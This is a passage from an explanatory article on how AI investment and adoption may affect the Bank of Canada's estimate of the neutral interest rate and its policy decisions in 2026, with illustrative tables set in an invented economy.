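Under this formula, however, the neutral rate rises in the long run only if the faster growth lasts. If AI adds 2% to output over ten years and growth then returns to its old pace, the long-run neutral rate does not change. The argument for a higher neutral rate therefore depends on whether AI will speed up productivity growth or just keep it going, a question Macklem asked in 2024.

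The table shows both effects in the invented economy with a neutral rate of 3%. Its central bank sets the policy rate at the neutral rate plus half the output gap.

| Situation | Neutral rate | Output gap | Policy rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 3.00% | 0% | 3.00% |
| Capacity grows first, neutral rate unchanged | 3.00% | −0.7% | 2.65% |
| Capacity grows first, neutral rate higher | 3.25% | −0.7% | 2.90% |
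| Demand has caught up | 3.25% | 0% | 3.25% |
| Spending runs ahead | 3.25% | +0.7% | 3.60% |

Some US central bankers have drawn firmer conclusions than Macklem. Kevin Warsh, whom President Trump chose to lead the Federal Reserve, has argued that AI will hold down inflation and so allow lower rates. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, has argued that AI may raise the neutral rate. They could both be right at different times, since AI can justify an interest rate of 2.65% in one year and 3.25% a few years later. But Warsh's argument depends on AI expanding capacity before it raises spending, and so far spending has risen first. Macklem expects AI to raise productivity eventually, but in his February 2026 speech he didn't draw any conclusion from that about the level of interest rates.

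### The 2026 estimates of the neutral rate

In April 2026 the Bank of Canada's Governing Council raised its estimate of the US neutral rate from 2.25–3.25% to 2.5–3.5%. The Bank attributed the increase mainly to the boost to US productivity from AI investment and adoption, partly offset by slower population growth. The Council left its estimate of the Canadian neutral rate at 2.25–3.25%.

Alves, Desgagnés and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the US and Canadian neutral rates*, give the staff analysis behind both ranges. They use several methods because each captures something different:

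- The overlapping-generations model follows households that borrow when young and save later, so it can include ageing, government debt and inequality.
- The risk-augmented growth model adds the extra saving that people do when they fear a rare but severe downturn.
- The term structure model infers the neutral rate that investors expect from bond yields and the exchange rate.
- The trend-cycle model, which the staff used only for Canada, looks for a slow-moving trend shared by many economic and financial series.

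| Method | US, 2025 | US, 2026 | Canada, 2025 | Canada, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping generations | 2.25–3.25% | 2.25–3.50% | 2.25–3.25% | 2.25–3.25% |
| Risk-augmented growth | 2.25–3.50% | 2.50–3.50% | 2.50–3.00% | 2.50–3.00% |
| Term structure | 2.75–3.25% | 2.75–3.50% | 2.75–3.25% | 2.75–3.50% |
| Trend-cycle | – | – | 2.50–3.50% | 2.50–3.50% |
| Overall assessment | 2.25–3.25% | 2.50–3.50% | 2.25–3.25% | 2.25–3.25% |

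The midpoint of each US model's range rose by about an eighth of a point, while the midpoint of the overall range rose by a quarter. Rounding may explain some of the difference, since the staff round every figure to the nearest quarter point. Judgement also contributed, because Alves and colleagues thought AI and other structural shifts could affect the US neutral rate in ways the models don't capture, and that these effects were more likely to raise it than lower it.

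Canada's neutral rate was pushed up by a higher US neutral rate, because Canadians borrow and save in global markets, and by the staff's expectation of faster productivity growth at home. The staff also expected slower population growth, which pushed the rate down because it leaves fewer new workers to equip and gives older savers more weight relative to younger borrowers. The Council's revisions to its 2028 forecast from a year earlier also partly offset each other. It raised trend productivity growth from 1.1% to 1.5% but cut growth in trend labour input from 0.6% to 0.1%, so forecast growth in potential output fell from 1.7% to 1.5%.

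AI could also affect the neutral rate by changing how income is divided between workers and the owners of capital. If firms automate more work, they need more machines and software per worker, and this demand for capital pushes the neutral rate up. Owners of capital tend to save more of their income, however, so a shift of income towards them could partly offset the increase. Alves and colleagues applied an existing statistical method to Canadian data and found that automation had tended to coincide with a falling labour share. They left this channel out of their main estimate because its effects are very uncertain.

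All of this analysis comes from the Governing Council and the staff. Macklem did not mention the neutral rate in his February speech, and he did not discuss AI's effect on it in his 2024 speech. In October 2024 he said the Bank would have to discover the neutral rate over time, according to investingLive's *BOC's Macklem* (2024). That applies to AI's effect on the rate as much as to any other effect.

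The Bank's current policy rate of 2.5% slightly restrains spending if the neutral rate is 2.25%, the bottom of the Canadian range. If the neutral rate is 3.25%, the top of the range, the policy rate is 0.75 points below neutral and encourages spending. The second possibility looks closer to the truth, since three of the staff's four methods put the neutral rate at 2.5% or higher. But Alves and colleagues warn that purely statistical models would give even wider ranges than theirs. AI moved the US estimate by about a quarter of a point, which is small compared with the one-point Canadian range.

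### Macklem's rules for a changing economy

Macklem's February speech set out how the Bank should act when it cannot tell a lasting change from a temporary one. His first rule was that monetary policy should not try to compensate for lost supply. He told reporters afterwards that more stimulus would be natural if the whole slowdown were cyclical, but that some of it was structural, so cutting rates too far would raise inflation later, according to Canadian Grocer's *Canada must ‘lean into’ economic disruption, BoC’s Macklem urges* (2026). In the speech, he also argued for restraint because too much stimulus could delay changes that the economy needs to make. For example, low interest rates might keep a manufacturer going for another two years in a market that tariffs have closed for good.

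Macklem's answer to the risk of a wrong diagnosis was to use more scenarios. To see how they help, suppose output is 1% lower than the Bank expected, and the Bank does not know how much of the shortfall comes from weak demand and how much from lost supply. The table shows the output gap after each of three possible responses.

| Cause of the shortfall | No rate cut | Cut that adds 0.5% to demand | Cut that adds 1% to demand |
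|---|---|---|---|
| All weak demand | −1.0% | −0.5% | 0% |
| Half and half | −0.5% | 0% | +0.5% |
| All lost supply | 0% | +0.5% | +1.0% |

The smaller cut never leaves a gap of more than half a point in either direction, while each of the other choices could leave a gap of a full point. This is a good reason to move in small steps, but it depends on the two kinds of error being equally harmful, and they may not be. In *Diagnosing change in the labour market*, a summary from May, the Bank of Canada (2026) reported that long-term unemployment was near historic highs and warned that it might erode skills and do lasting damage to workers' prospects. If the Bank mistakes weak demand for a structural problem, this loss of skills may make some of the weakness structural.

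Macklem also warned against relying on averages, because strong demand in some sectors may raise inflation by more than weakness elsewhere lowers it. Suppose half the economy has an output gap of +2% and the other half has a gap of −2%. If firms with too many orders raise prices readily but firms with too few are slow to cut them, inflation might rise by 0.6 points in the first half and fall by only 0.2 points in the second. Overall inflation would then be 0.2 points higher, even though the average output gap is zero. AI could easily produce this pattern if data-centre builders are short of electricians while accounting firms stop hiring juniors. Macklem said that since the pandemic the Bank had developed models with several linked sectors.

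Businesses' survey responses support Macklem's view that interest rates have little effect on AI adoption. Many firms that don't use AI said that it does not meet their needs or that their workers lack the skills, according to Alexopoulos, and a quarter-point rate cut would not fix either problem.

### Young workers as a test case

Macklem would distinguish structural from cyclical weakness by looking at how evenly the weakness is spread across the labour market. Experience suggests that an ordinary downturn weakens hiring almost everywhere, though more in some jobs than in others. He said structural change is probably involved if unemployment, vacancies, job losses and the chances of finding work differ unusually across sectors, occupations and age groups.

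Youth unemployment in Canada is hard to interpret because AI and a weak economy could both be keeping young people out of work. In a May speech, *Canada’s labour market*, Bank of Canada Deputy Governor Nicolas Vincent pointed out that the overall unemployment rate had risen from about 5% in early 2023 to 6.9% in April 2026, although firms had not become more likely to lay people off. The problem is weak hiring. Nearly one in four of the long-term unemployed is aged 15 to 24, more than twice the proportion in 2022, according to Investment Executive's *Education, training need rethinking amid changing job market dynamics*. Vincent noted that youth unemployment always rises more sharply in a slowdown, but thought this rise was large enough to suggest other causes as well.

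To see roughly how Macklem's test would work, suppose young job-seekers used to have a 30% chance of finding work in any given month. The chance falls to 26% in most occupations but to 18% in those most exposed to AI, where a third of these job-seekers are looking. The average chance falls by about 6.7 points. The 4-point fall that all occupations share looks cyclical. The extra 8 points in exposed occupations look structural, and they account for the other 2.7 points of the average fall. If the Bank blamed weak demand for the whole fall, it would try to offset a demand problem two-thirds larger than the real one.

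Tariffs, like AI, hit some sectors harder than others, so an uneven labour market could reflect trade. The Bank could partly deal with this by comparing occupations only within sectors that sell little to the United States. It would still have plenty of data, because the private-sector industries that rely heavily on US exports account for just 8% of employment. A harder problem is that a downturn may itself push firms to automate, as Gita Gopinath warned. The weak economy and AI would then both be causes of the same lost job, and comparing occupations could not separate their effects.

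Even a correct diagnosis would not settle what the Bank should do, because AI and tariffs affect supply differently. Tariffs make the economy less productive, so Macklem's rule about lost supply applies to them directly. But when AI replaces a junior analyst, the firm still gets the analysis, and the analyst is free to produce something else. If employers would hire the analyst for other work once they had more customers, the economy has spare capacity and lower interest rates can help. If the analyst needs two years of retraining first, lower rates would mostly push up wages and prices where workers are already scarce. A structural cause therefore does not rule out a rate cut, but the Bank also needs to know how easily displaced workers can move into other jobs.

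The evidence so far suggests that AI accounts for a small part of the overall weakness in the labour market. Alexopoulos cited a Statistics Canada study in which almost 90% of businesses that had adopted AI reported no effect on staffing, about 6% reported a decrease and roughly 4% said AI had created jobs. The study dates from 2025 and counts businesses, so it could miss a few large employers that have stopped recruiting graduates. Still, it gives the Bank little reason to attribute most of the rise in unemployment to AI. The sensible response in this test case would be to offset the weakness shared by all occupations, and to see whether displaced young people find work elsewhere before responding to the rest.

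Vincent said that interest rates could deal with cyclical forces, but that the Bank's decisions will be less clear-cut the more structural change accompanies economic shocks (Mukherjee and Ljunggren, 2026, *Complex labor market is making Bank of Canada's job harder, says official*).

### From 2.25% to 2.5%

The Bank held its policy rate at 2.25% in January 2026, at the bottom of its neutral range, and many economists thought this was giving the economy a slight boost. The rate was still 2.25% on 2 September, according to The Canadian Press' *Text of the Bank of Canada's latest policy interest rate decision* (2026). In his speech on 21 September, Macklem turned from structural forces to how renewed trade tensions and high energy prices were shifting the risks. Tariffs threatened growth, while expensive oil threatened to raise inflation.

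Energy prices led the Bank to raise its policy rate to 2.5% on October 28, its first increase since July 2023 (Trinh, 2026, *Bank of Canada raises interest rate as inflation projected to worsen*). Inflation had reached 3.2% in September, almost entirely because of energy and related transport costs. The Bank raised its inflation forecast for 2027 from 2.0% to 3.1% and its growth forecast for 2026 from 0.7% to 1.0%, according to BNN Bloomberg. Macklem said the Bank needed to reduce the risk of energy prices spilling over into broader inflation, given higher inflation ahead and a resilient economy.

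The Governing Council gave the same reason in its deliberations. Its members agreed that monetary policy cannot lower global energy prices but can stop them from leading to broader inflation, according to The Canadian Press' *Further interest rate hikes might be needed* (2026). Businesses had largely not yet passed their higher costs on to consumers, but the Bank's surveys suggested they expected to raise some prices over the next year.

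Neither Macklem's stated reason nor The Canadian Press' account of the deliberations mentions AI. AI may have had a small influence through the Bank's estimates, which assume that it adds 0.2 percentage points a year to growth in potential output. In the invented economy, 0.2% more capacity justifies a policy rate only 0.1 points lower, less than half the smallest step the Bank usually takes. The inflation forecast for 2027 changed by 1.1 points, far more than AI could plausibly have contributed in a year.

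Macklem said in October that the Bank might need to raise the rate further but would proceed carefully. Baystreet.ca's *Bank Of Canada Governor Hints At December Rate Hike* interpreted his November speech to the Economic Club of Canada as saying that rates were likely to rise again. The Bank will announce its next decision on 9 December (Bank of Canada, 2026). RBC's *Inflation Worries Driving BoC and Fed Interest Rate Hikes* (2026) reported expectations that both the Bank and the Federal Reserve would raise rates by a quarter point that day, but described the Bank as removing support from its economy and the Fed as adding restraint. A Canadian rate of 2.75% would be in the middle of the Bank's neutral range. If AI and other forces have already pushed the neutral rate to the top of that range, a rate of 2.75% would still encourage spending while inflation is above 3%.
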